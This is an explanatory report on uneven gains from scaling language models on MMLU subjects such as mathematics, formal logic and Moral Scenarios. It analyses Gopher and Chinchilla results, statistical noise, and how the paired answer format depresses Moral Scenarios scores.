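# Uneven gains from scaling language models on moral reasoning and mathematics, and what they show about memorisation and generalisation

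## Scaling, memorisation and generalisation: the terms and the rival explanations

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Since about 2020, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means giving a model more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from, or both.

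Average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning rose as language models grew, but some subjects lagged. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) compared Gopher, then DeepMind's largest model, with smaller models of the same design and reported that mathematics and logic gained less from size than knowledge-heavy subjects did. Results from Chinchilla, a 2022 successor, raised the same question of why some subjects gained less. Some readers took the lag as a sign that models store patterns and do not learn rules. Others blamed the tests, the size of the models or the way developers trained them. These explanations lead to different predictions, and comparing them requires a few basic concepts.

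### How a language model learns to predict text

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives each kind of token a number. A model then treats the probability of a whole passage as a product:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Supplying those factors is the model's entire task.

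The model calculates the factors in a very long computation whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. The parameters start at random values. The training program feeds in a stretch of text such as "the cat jumped on the", compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It does this for billions or trillions of tokens. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains that nobody has to label the data, because the next item in the sequence serves as the correct answer. Developers then test the model on text kept out of training, where recalling the exact passage should not help.

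The usual measure of error is called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Rae and colleagues trace this measure to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who showed in 1948 that it is also a compression rate. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. Dividing the total loss in bits by the text's length in bytes gives bits per byte, and a lower figure means better prediction.

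### What scaling changes

Scaling can increase the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the compute (C), which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the approximation C ≈ 6ND. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to six.

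In scaling, it matters whether the parameters, the training data or the computation has grown. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters, 70 billion, but was trained on more than four times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took about 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes the two budgets as the same. Most other large models of the period, including OpenAI's GPT-3, were also trained on about 300 billion tokens, so they differ far more in parameters than in data.

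A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the loss of many trained models. Kaplan and colleagues' law for parameters, when data is plentiful, has the form

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. A tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The gains are steady but each costs more than the last, and they have to level off somewhere, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that limit into their own formula:

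L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls a model capacity-limited when parameters are the bottleneck, since more text then mostly repeats patterns that the model cannot fully represent. A model is data-limited when it has seen too little text for its size. The same work cautions that such laws describe the range over which researchers fitted them and are not theorems.

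### Why a lower loss need not raise every score

The loss is an average over every token in the text, while a test score depends on a few tokens in a few subjects. Suppose that one token in 100,000 completes a step of formal logic. A model that cut its loss on those tokens from two bits to zero would lower its average loss by 0.00002 bits, too little to notice on a chart. The average can also fall a long way through better prediction of spelling, names and stock phrases, without any improvement in logic. Rae and colleagues concede that text prediction is "only an approximation to any specific goal or application", since the model has to predict everything in the sequence.

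Averages also hide differences between models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can reach the same loss with their errors spread differently, which may reflect different abilities. Kaplan and colleagues had already left this question open, comparing the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth in total without showing which technologies drive it.

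A scoring rule that gives no partial credit can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. On a multiple-choice test, researchers typically count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If a wrong option stays at 0.30, the probability of the right option can rise from 0.10 to 0.28 without changing the score, and a small further rise then makes the answer correct. Tasks with long answers behave similarly. If a sum needs ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each right with probability 0.9, independently, it produces the whole answer about 35% of the time. At 0.99, it does so about 90% of the time.

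For these reasons researchers often model a test score as an S-shaped (logistic) function of the loss. The score stays near chance while the loss is high, rises as the loss falls through a middle range, and levels off near a ceiling. Each task has its own curve, so the score on one may be rising while the score on another is still near chance. But many tasks do not follow an S-curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, distinguish six patterns: predictable improvement, breakthrough (flat, then steep), inverse scaling (a score that falls as models grow), nonmonotonic change, noise, and no trend. U-shaped scaling, where a score falls and later recovers, is a case of nonmonotonic change.

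*LLMs on the Line* (2025), however, argues that if two models learn from the same data and reach the same loss, they will also have similar losses on many other tasks, almost regardless of their design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of expressing the loss). The correspondence leaves less room for hidden differences between models and suggests that those differences come mainly from training data. It does not imply that models improve evenly across subjects, because two models with equal loss could both be good at history and poor at logic.

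### Memorisation and generalisation

The simplest definition of memorisation is word-for-word reproduction of training text. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) describes this definition as prominent in the literature and contrasts memorisation with generalisation, the use of underlying patterns to produce new outputs. The definition is too narrow for this report. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work on models that combine several partly overlapping passages into an answer that no single passage contains in full.

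Addition shows what lies between the extremes. Imagine three models that all complete "17 + 25 =" with 42.

- One has stored the line "17 + 25 = 42" from a web page. Asked for 17 + 26, it has nothing to go on, and may well answer 42 again.
- Another holds several partial rules. A number in the high teens plus one in the mid-twenties gives something between 38 and 47; a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 5 gives something ending in 2. Only 42 satisfies both. This model can also get 17 + 26 right, if it has a rule for 7 and 6, but it is lost on 4,817 + 3,925 if it has no range rules for numbers of that size.
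- The last carries out the procedure that children learn in school. It adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and adds the tens. The same steps give 8,742 for the longer sum.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call a collection of partial rules a "bag of heuristics" and treat it as an alternative to both memorisation and a true algorithm. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, likewise describe a range from reciting long passages to fresh reasoning. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France falls somewhere in the middle, because a model must have learned that particular fact but can use it in new sentences.

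A correct answer therefore says little about how the model reached it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the point with the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?". A model might output all 31 digits because it saw them in training, or because it can multiply. Their remedy is to count bits. Let x be a training example, θ a reference model that captures the general process behind the data, and θ̂ the model under study. If H is the length of the shortest encoding, then

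unintended memorisation of x = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

This is the number of bits the studied model saves beyond what general competence saves. If the reference model can multiply, this extra saving is close to zero for the digits of 2¹⁰⁰. A random string of the same length follows no rule, so every bit saved on it counts as memorisation.

Few test designers can measure bits in this way, so most studies of exam questions define the terms by behaviour. Memorisation means answering from stored examples or surface patterns, so success depends on the training data containing something similar. Generalisation means answering by a rule that also works on cases unlike those in training. The distinction is a matter of degree, and it suits arithmetic better than ethics, which has no agreed procedure comparable to carrying the 1 in addition.

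### Five explanations of uneven gains

The memorisation account holds that a larger model mainly stores more of its training text. On this account, its score rises in subjects where that text contains the test questions or close relatives of them, and stalls where answering requires a rule. Rae and colleagues raise two milder possibilities of this kind. Test questions may have leaked into the training data (contamination), and some tests may contain surface cues that give away the right option (exploitable statistics). If the account is correct, performance should break down when researchers change the names, numbers or wording of a question but keep its logic. The size of the change matters, because a model that relies on a collection of heuristics still answers correctly when 26 replaces 25 but fails on longer numbers. If a light alteration leaves the score intact, that refutes only the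 crudest version of the account.

The compression account starts from what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. A model cannot store everything, so it predicts unseen text best by finding regularities that cover many passages. For example, one short procedure adds any of the million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model should learn such a rule when it saves enough bits across the training text. Proofs and moral arguments may be too rare, or their wording too irregular, to justify the parameters needed to capture their regularities. If so, bits per byte on such text should stay high or fall little as models scale, and scores should stagnate in the subjects where bits per byte improves least. This is hard to check because a mathematical text can compress well thanks to its stock phrases while the tokens that carry the answer remain hard to predict. Rushing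 and Gomez-Lavin also consider the compression hypothesis under-tested, because little work has measured how complex trained models are.

Critics of the tests attribute the uneven gains to how models are tested rather than how they learn. A confusing answer format, a wrong answer key or an all-or-nothing metric can keep a score low regardless of the model's ability. Lourie and colleagues note that details such as the number of answer options can change the shape of a scaling trend. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin go further and doubt whether tests built for people measure the same ability in a machine. If the critics are right, the gap between subjects should shrink or disappear when the same model is given the same content in another format. The new format may be easier, so a fair comparison also changes the format for the subjects that did gain.

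Others hold that the models were too small. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and Rae and colleagues write that on some tasks scale seems to "unlock" a large improvement. On this view, a flat score is the bottom of the S-curve and should rise at some greater scale with the training method unchanged. A flat score can't refute this explanation, because its supporters can always ask for a bigger model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the strong form of the scaling hypothesis unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when. It becomes testable only if someone names the task and the scale beforehand.

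The last explanation is that text prediction is a poor way to learn reasoning. The average loss gives a comma the same weight as the final line of a proof, so the signal to get the proof right is faint. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, sceptics of scaling say that size cannot make up for "dumb" learning techniques. If so, other kinds of training should help where size did not. An obvious candidate is training with a verifiable reward, in which the answer is checked automatically and whatever the model did is reinforced if the check succeeds. The clearest evidence would be a higher score with the same number of parameters, although the extra training also uses compute and may include problems much like those in the test.

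Several of these accounts could be true at once, even of the same subject. Poor compression and a weak signal are especially close, since in both the loss does little to make a model learn the rule. Testing the first requires measuring how compressible the text is, while testing the second requires measuring the effect of a different kind of training.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding that would tell against it |
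|---|---|---|
| Memorised patterns | Scores break when researchers alter the questions and keep their logic | Scores hold on questions far from anything in training |
| Poor compression | Bits per byte on the lagging subjects stay high or fall little with scale | Such text compresses steadily better while scores stay flat |
| Faulty test | The gap closes when the same model gets the same content in another format | The gap persists across several sound formats |
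| Models too small | The score rises at greater scale with the training method unchanged | The score stays flat or falls well past the scale that someone named beforehand |
| Weak training signal | Other training raises the score at the same number of parameters | Other training does not help, while more text prediction does |

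## Gopher and Chinchilla on 57 exam subjects

Much of the early evidence about uneven gains comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects ranging from Elementary Mathematics to Professional Law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online material, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. The scored part has 14,079 questions, with an average of 247 per subject and at least 100 in each.

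Each prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, and then presents the new question and its four options, ending with "Answer:". The letter the model rates most probable counts as its answer, so it can't write out any working. One High School Mathematics question is how many times three lights, which blink every two, three and five seconds, all blink together during a seven-minute dance, counting both the beginning and the end. A person could work out that the lights coincide every 30 seconds, divide 420 by 30 to get 14, and add one for the start, but the model has to pick the letter for 15 without writing down any of these steps.

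### GPT-3's profile in 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters averaged 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would get. The version with 175 billion averaged 43.9%. Its scores ranged from 69% in US Foreign Policy to 26% in College Chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were heavy in mathematics or calculation. It scored 47.4% in College Medicine but 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics, an odd pattern by human standards.

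Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 learned facts more easily than procedures. It could spell out PEMDAS, the American mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations (parentheses first, then exponents, and so on), yet it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A single error is weak evidence for this idea, which also doesn't explain low scores in subjects that need no calculation, such as Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, where each question requires judging two short stories at once.

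Factors other than size also affected scores. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on other question-and-answer collections, scored 48.9%, five points above a GPT-3 sixteen times its size. Training on extra text about a subject helped less than one might hope. When the MMLU team trained RoBERTa, a small model, on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before training it on law questions, it scored 36.1% in Professional Law, against 32.8% without the summaries.

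The team also looked for signs that the models had memorised questions. A memorised question should have wording that the model can predict well, so memorisation should lead to higher scores in subjects with more predictable wording. Those subjects instead tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. This is evidence against wholesale memorisation of the test. But the comparison uses subject averages, so it can't rule out memorisation of a few questions in each subject. It also doesn't test for a looser kind of memorisation, in which a model relies on similar questions.

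### Gopher: more parameters, same text

Rae and colleagues trained every model in DeepMind's Gopher family on the same collection of text and for the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Differences between the models therefore come from the number of parameters or the compute that grows with it, not from the data. By the 6ND rule, Gopher took about 670 times as much compute to train as the 417-million-parameter model.

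The table gives scores in per cent for four members of the family, and for Chinchilla.

| Subject | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | Gopher, 280B | Chinchilla, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 25.7 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Elementary Mathematics | 26.7 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| High School Mathematics | 27.0 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| High School Statistics | 38.4 | 25.5 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
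| College Mathematics | 27.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Econometrics | 22.8 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 43.0 | 38.6 |
| Formal Logic | 17.5 | 26.2 | 18.3 | 35.7 | 33.3 |
| Moral Scenarios | 24.7 | 27.3 | 24.1 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
| Moral Disputes | 24.0 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 66.8 | 77.5 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came in the last step within the Gopher family, from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters. Moral Disputes, which largely tests knowledge of what philosophers have argued, rose by 38 points in that step. Moral Scenarios rose by 16 points and Formal Logic by 17, each about half the average gain of 30.5.

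Scores on High School Mathematics stayed at chance despite a 39-fold increase in parameters. The results are consistent with a test of 270 questions, on which guessing would average 25%, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. All four models scored within one standard deviation of that average, so the drop from 27.0% to 23.0% is not evidence that larger models do worse.

Small models can also score well above or below 25% without having learned the subject. In High School Statistics, the three smaller models scored 38.4%, 25.5% and 47.2%, which is hard to explain by increasing knowledge. A model that always answers B, for example, scores the percentage of questions whose correct answer is B, and similar answer patterns may explain some of the swings.

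Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best smaller model on each of 152 tasks, including 57 from MMLU. Of the 152 tasks, Gopher did no better on 16, improved on the smaller model's score by up to 25% on 57, and improved by more than 25% on 79. Moral Scenarios (up 47%) and Formal Logic (up 36%) were in the last group, although Gopher still scored far lower on both than on the average subject. Scores rose 23% on College Mathematics and fell 12% on High School Mathematics. The reputation of Moral Scenarios and Formal Logic as subjects that scaling makes worse comes from the later comparison with Chinchilla.

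The Gopher team was pessimistic about mathematics and logic, writing that for certain kinds of task "it is unlikely that scale alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". They pointed to subjects including Abstract Algebra and High School Mathematics, where smaller models had beaten Gopher. The claim covers only some tasks, but the evidence for it was still thin, because scores are also flat at the bottom of an S-curve. Scores on MMLU as a whole had been nearly flat up to 7.1 billion parameters, which would have supported the same conclusion about the entire exam, but the next model, Gopher, scored 60%.

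### Chinchilla: fewer parameters, more text

A few months later, a second DeepMind team questioned how the field was using its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that the best model size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, and tested this by training Chinchilla with 70 billion.

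Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and tied on two, Machine Learning and Medical Genetics. It lost on College Mathematics, Econometrics, Moral Scenarios and Formal Logic.

Chinchilla is the newer and generally better model, but Gopher has four times as many parameters and did better in all four of the subjects where Chinchilla lost. This suggests, if anything, that more parameters help in these subjects, so the losses are not evidence that models get worse at logic and morals as they grow. Chinchilla's extra training text may have hurt its scores, but it also had fewer parameters, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

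Increasing model size from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters, with the same training text, raised the score by 16.1 points in Moral Scenarios but only 0.7 in High School Mathematics. Moving from Gopher to Chinchilla lowered the Moral Scenarios score by 3.7 points and raised the High School Mathematics score by 8.2. Attributing the poor results in both subjects to one general weakness in reasoning leaves unexplained why the scores did not move together.

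Other mathematics subjects gained from the Chinchilla recipe too. Going by question counts inferred from the scores, the four mathematics subjects in the table have 964 questions in total. The 7.1-billion-parameter model answered about 288 correctly, Gopher 336 and Chinchilla 402. Chinchilla's gain over Gopher was 6.8 percentage points, close to its average gain of 7.6 across the whole exam. Mathematics scores were still far behind those in other subjects, but on this comparison progress was no longer stalled.

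Chinchilla is a quarter the size of Gopher, but it did better at mathematics with about the same compute. This counts against the view that the models were simply too small, and suggests that Gopher lacked training text as much as parameters. The result doesn't show what Chinchilla gained from the extra text. It could have learned more general rules, or memorised more worked examples that happened to resemble the exam.

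Other changes also complicate the comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and altered the mix of sources. The most relevant change here was to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Gopher's tokeniser first standardised characters, which turned x² into x2. Chinchilla's skipped that step, which the team says particularly helped with mathematics and chemistry. MMLU questions use other notations for powers, so the benefit would have come mainly through cleaner training text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Chinchilla's settings on only 300 billion tokens would have separated these effects, but DeepMind reported no such model.

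Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include the exam questions. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this concern about their text-prediction tests and put more weight on MMLU, where they thought leakage was less of a problem. They did not test for leakage by rewording the questions.

### How much of the four losses is chance

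A score on 100 questions is a rough estimate. Had the students collected a different 100 College Mathematics questions of the same kind, both models would have scored somewhat differently. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on n questions each, and we treat the results as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

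Gaps smaller than one standard error are common even between equally able models. Researchers usually want about two before they take a gap seriously.

The calculation needs the number of questions in each subject, but Hendrycks and colleagues give only the minimum of 100. The scores help narrow it down. Every College Mathematics score in the table is a whole percentage, which is consistent with exactly 100 questions. The Econometrics scores of 38.6% and 43.0% fit 44 and 49 correct answers out of 114, and the Formal Logic scores fit 42 and 45 out of 126. The usual figure for Moral Scenarios is 895, but we can't confirm it from the scores, because with that many questions almost any score to one decimal place is possible.

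| Subject | Questions | Gopher's lead in questions | Lead in points | Standard error in points | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Scenarios | 895 | 33 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| College Mathematics | 100 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Econometrics | 114 | 5 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal Logic | 126 | 3 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects. In three of them the margin was only five, five and three questions, which is too small to be evidence of a real difference. The gap on Moral Scenarios is more suggestive, but two equally able models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about one time in nine. These are also Chinchilla's four worst results out of 57, so they probably include some bad luck.

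If Chinchilla's true gain had been 7.6 points in every subject, its results in College Mathematics, Econometrics and Formal Logic would be 1.7 to 1.9 standard errors below expectation. With 57 subjects, chance alone would put two or three that far down. Moral Scenarios would be 4.9 standard errors below expectation, which chance does not explain. The data therefore show that Moral Scenarios did not share in the general improvement, but they don't establish that Chinchilla was worse than Gopher at it.

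Much of the remaining unevenness between Gopher and Chinchilla may also be noise. Across the 57 subjects, the gains have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and sampling error alone produces roughly 4 to 6 points for a subject with 100 to 250 questions. Within the Gopher family, however, the gains from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters have a standard deviation of about 15 points, far more than sampling error could produce.

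The formula above wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. A question that both got right, or both got wrong, says nothing about which is better. A paired test uses only the questions on which they differed. Let b be the number that only Gopher answered correctly and c the number that only Chinchilla did. If the models are equally able, b and c should be about equal, and the lead in standard errors is

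(b − c) / √(b + c)

For Moral Scenarios, b − c is 33. If the two models' answers were unrelated, they would differ on about 424 questions, and the lead would again be 1.6 standard errors. The models share most of their training text, so they probably agree more often than that. The lead would exceed 2 standard errors if they differed on fewer than about 270 questions, and would be 2.3 if they differed on only 201. If they differed on more than 424, it would be less than 1.6.

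Nobody outside DeepMind can run this test, because it requires each model's answer to each question and the published results give only percentages by subject. Outsiders can't regenerate the answers either, since Hoffmann and colleagues state that they will not release Chinchilla. The missing answers would hardly matter for the three smaller subjects. In College Mathematics, the strongest evidence of a real difference would be if Gopher correctly answered every question that Chinchilla did, plus five more. Even then, equally good models that differed on five questions would split them five to nil, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. In Formal Logic, the equivalent split is three to nil, which would occur one time in four.

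Even a paired test would not account for variation between training runs. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once, and a second run with different random starting values would have given somewhat different answers.

### Whether past gains predict later ones

If some subjects are inherently hard for language models, they should gain little from each model to the next, while easy subjects gain a lot. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this by comparing each task's improvement from a small Gopher model to the 7.1-billion-parameter version with its improvement from there to 280 billion. The correlation was about zero, both on MMLU and on BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks. The gains up to Gopher did not predict the gains from Gopher to Chinchilla either. For Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the first gain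 accounted for 4% of the variation in the second.

Taken at face value, this is bad news for any theory that sorts subjects into those that language models can learn and those that they can't. Several commenters blamed noise. The author replied that noise should produce a negative correlation, for a reason known as regression to the mean. Suppose a subject scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ on three successive models. A lucky x₂ raises the first gain, x₂ − x₁, and lowers the second, x₃ − x₂, by the same amount. Write k for the covariance between the true gains, σ² for the variance of the luck in x₂, and s₁ and s₂ for the standard deviations of the two gains across subjects. Then, if luck strikes each model separately,

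correlation = (k − σ²) / (s₁s₂)

If every score is pure noise with the same variance, this correlation is −1/2. Real differences in difficulty raise it, and the author argued that it would be a strange coincidence if the two effects cancelled every time.

The MMLU figures suggest that a correlation near zero doesn't require such a coincidence. Across subjects, the gain from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the gain from 7.1 billion to 280 billion has one of about 15. The noise in a typical score of the 7.1-billion-parameter model is about 3.5 points. If the true gains were unrelated, the formula would give a correlation of −3.5² / (6 × 15), or about −0.14. Noise has this little effect because real differences between subjects make the second gain vary so much. A correlation based on 57 subjects has a standard error of about 0.13, so one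 graph could easily show zero.

Noise also makes the first gain nearly useless as a predictor. Because the small models were close to guessing, sampling error in the two scores would account for about two thirds of the gain's variance. One commenter made the same point after a regression on three smaller models' scores explained only 8% of the variation in the larger model's. For the smallest models, the post does report a negative correlation, as one would expect when both gains are mostly noise. In the comparison with Chinchilla, the second gain is largely noise, which leaves little to predict.

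For MMLU, noise and small models near chance explain the result well enough. I would not extend this explanation to PaLM, whose models were larger. One commenter thought the PaLM results actually showed a positive correlation, especially after a rescaling that treats a step from 90% to 95% as bigger than one from 50% to 55%. S-curves could also explain the result without noise. A subject whose score has just risen sharply may be close to its ceiling, while one whose score has been flat may be about to improve, so the last gain is a poor guide to the next even when each curve is perfectly regular.

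Averages over many subjects are easier to forecast. With 14,079 questions, the standard error of an overall MMLU score is about 0.4 points. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-curves to overall scores and extended them across a tenfold increase in compute, and the forecasts missed by 6 percentage points on average. But the method needs models that have already made some progress. The largest Gopher model's 60% would have been hard to predict from the three smaller models' scores of 25.7%, 27.3% and 29.5%. Human forecasters also underestimated progress. In 2021, 73 of them competed to predict the best MMLU score, and their average forecast for June 2023 was 63.4%, but Chinchilla had already reached 67.6% by March 2022.

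## The Moral Scenarios test and its answer format

Chance does not explain why Moral Scenarios missed the general improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla, and yet its questions look easy. In an example that Hendrycks and colleagues print, the first scenario is "I drive very fast when I'm on a racetrack" and the second is "I drive very fast when I'm in the suburbs". The model has to decide in which of the two the main character does something clearly morally wrong. The released version of the test adds a yardstick, "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". Every question has the same four options:

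| Letter | Text of the option | Meaning in this example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, Wrong | Both drivers do wrong |
| B | Wrong, Not wrong | Only the racetrack driver does wrong |
| C | Not wrong, Wrong | Only the suburban driver does wrong |
| D | Not wrong, Not wrong | Neither driver does wrong |

The answer is C. Most adults would get there without any training in ethics, but GPT-3 scored close to chance on the subject.

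### Where the scenarios and their answers came from

MMLU took the scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of short texts about everyday conduct that much of the same team introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Crowd workers wrote first-person cases in pairs, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled the cases, and the team dropped those with low agreement. Corey Morris's *MMLU’s Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn’t Measure What You Think it Measures* (2023) gives the agreement threshold as four people out of five.

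That threshold alone would let many borderline cases through, because five random raters agree by four to one or better 37.5% of the time when opinion on a case is evenly split. But there were probably few such cases to begin with, since raters in India agreed with 93.9% of the labels. A person who agreed that often would get both verdicts right on about 88% of pairs, which is a rough ceiling for the paired format.

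Agreement on a label doesn't make it correct. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which compares human and model judgements on scenarios from an ethics benchmark, warns that majority labels can hide minority views. This matters less for Moral Scenarios than for most moral tests, because its question is about ordinary standards, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to identify them.

Mistakes in the answer key are probably too rare to pull a good score on Moral Scenarios down to 25% or 40%. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each of the 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and in Virology the figure was 57%. In Moral Scenarios, the experts found 97 sound questions, three that need more background before anyone could call the conduct wrong, and no wrong labels. With none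 in 100, the rate of wrong labels among all 895 questions is probably below 3%. The experts had no textbook to check a moral label against, so this finding is less certain than it would be in chemistry.

### Why the format is hard

To answer correctly, a model has to judge both scenarios, find the option that lists the two verdicts in the right order and output its letter. In the standard test, it has to do all of this while calculating a single token. In most other subjects, the options mean something by themselves. A model that associates France with Paris can favour the option "Paris" without looking at the other options, but it can't assess "Wrong, Not wrong" until it has judged both scenarios.

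In the 2020 MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues noted beside their example that the format "hinders UnifiedQA performance substantially". UnifiedQA writes its answer as text, and the team took the option that shared the most tokens with that text as the model's answer. This method may be part of the problem, because options B and C contain the same words in a different order and counting shared words can't distinguish them.

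Even a model that has no difficulty with the answer letters would score lower on pairs of scenarios than on single ones. If it judges single scenarios correctly with probability p, and its errors on the two scenarios in a question are independent, it gets both right with probability p², which is 64% when p = 0.8.

Independence is an assumption, but relaxing it changes little. If the model's errors all fell on the same questions, it would get 80% of pairs right, and if they never coincided it would get 60%. So a model that judges 80% of single scenarios correctly, and judges them the same way when they come in pairs, should score between 60% and 80% on the paired test. Anything lower means that it lost points in matching verdicts to letters. A simple way to include that loss is

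paired score = m × p² + (1 − m) × 1/4

where m is the share of questions on which the model matches its verdicts to the right letter, and it guesses on the others. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.5 the paired score is 44.5%, and as m approaches zero it sinks to 25%, however good the moral judgement behind it.

The paired score alone can't separate p from m. Chinchilla's 36.5%, for instance, fits both a model that judges 80% of single scenarios correctly but matches 30% of verdict pairs to the right letter, and a model that judges 60% correctly and matches every pair.

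A comparison of the two formats also has to account for chance. Guessing yields 50% on a yes-or-no question and 25% on a question with four options, so a model with no moral knowledge would gain 25 points from splitting each question in two. The cleanest remedy is to put the single verdicts back into pairs and count a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right, which makes the chance level 25% in both formats.

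### Splitting the questions

Corey Morris, who had built a website for comparing open models on MMLU, became curious about Moral Scenarios because Firefly-ziya-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, scored significantly below chance on it despite doing well for its size on MMLU overall. Across all the open models on a public leaderboard, accuracy on Moral Scenarios was the third lowest of MMLU's 57 subjects.

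He first split each question into two. Each new question asks whether the main character of one scenario does something clearly morally wrong, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. Accuracy was "37% better" on these than on the originals.

That phrase could mean 37 percentage points or 37% of the original score. The first is more likely, at least if the figure includes the weaker models. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, scored about 25% on the paired questions, which is roughly chance. Increasing that score by 37% would give only 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions.

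What the result shows depends on whether the gain is 37% in relative terms or 37 percentage points. A model that judges 73% of single scenarios correctly and makes independent errors gets 53% of pairs right. Since 73 is 37% more than 53, a relative gain of 37% could arise even if the model had no trouble matching its judgements to answer letters. Independent errors alone could not produce a gain of 37 percentage points, because the gap between accuracy on single scenarios (p) and accuracy on pairs (p²) is never more than 25 points.

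Corey Morris then tried to find out which part of the format lowered accuracy, testing only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Both scenarios stayed in the prompt, but the models now answered with a brief statement about each one rather than a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose to its level on single scenarios. Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of the accuracy it had lost, which suggests that the presence of a second scenario itself made the task harder for the smaller model.

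Next he brought the letters back, but had the models assess each scenario in writing before choosing a letter. Accuracy fell only slightly. He takes the fall as a sign that matching verdicts to options adds difficulty, but its small size is at least as informative, because it shows that the models could mostly find the right letter once they had written their verdicts. They struggled when they had to judge and match in a single step. Short statements also let a model finish with the first scenario before starting on the second, so this design doesn't fully separate the effect of the letters from the effect of writing things down.

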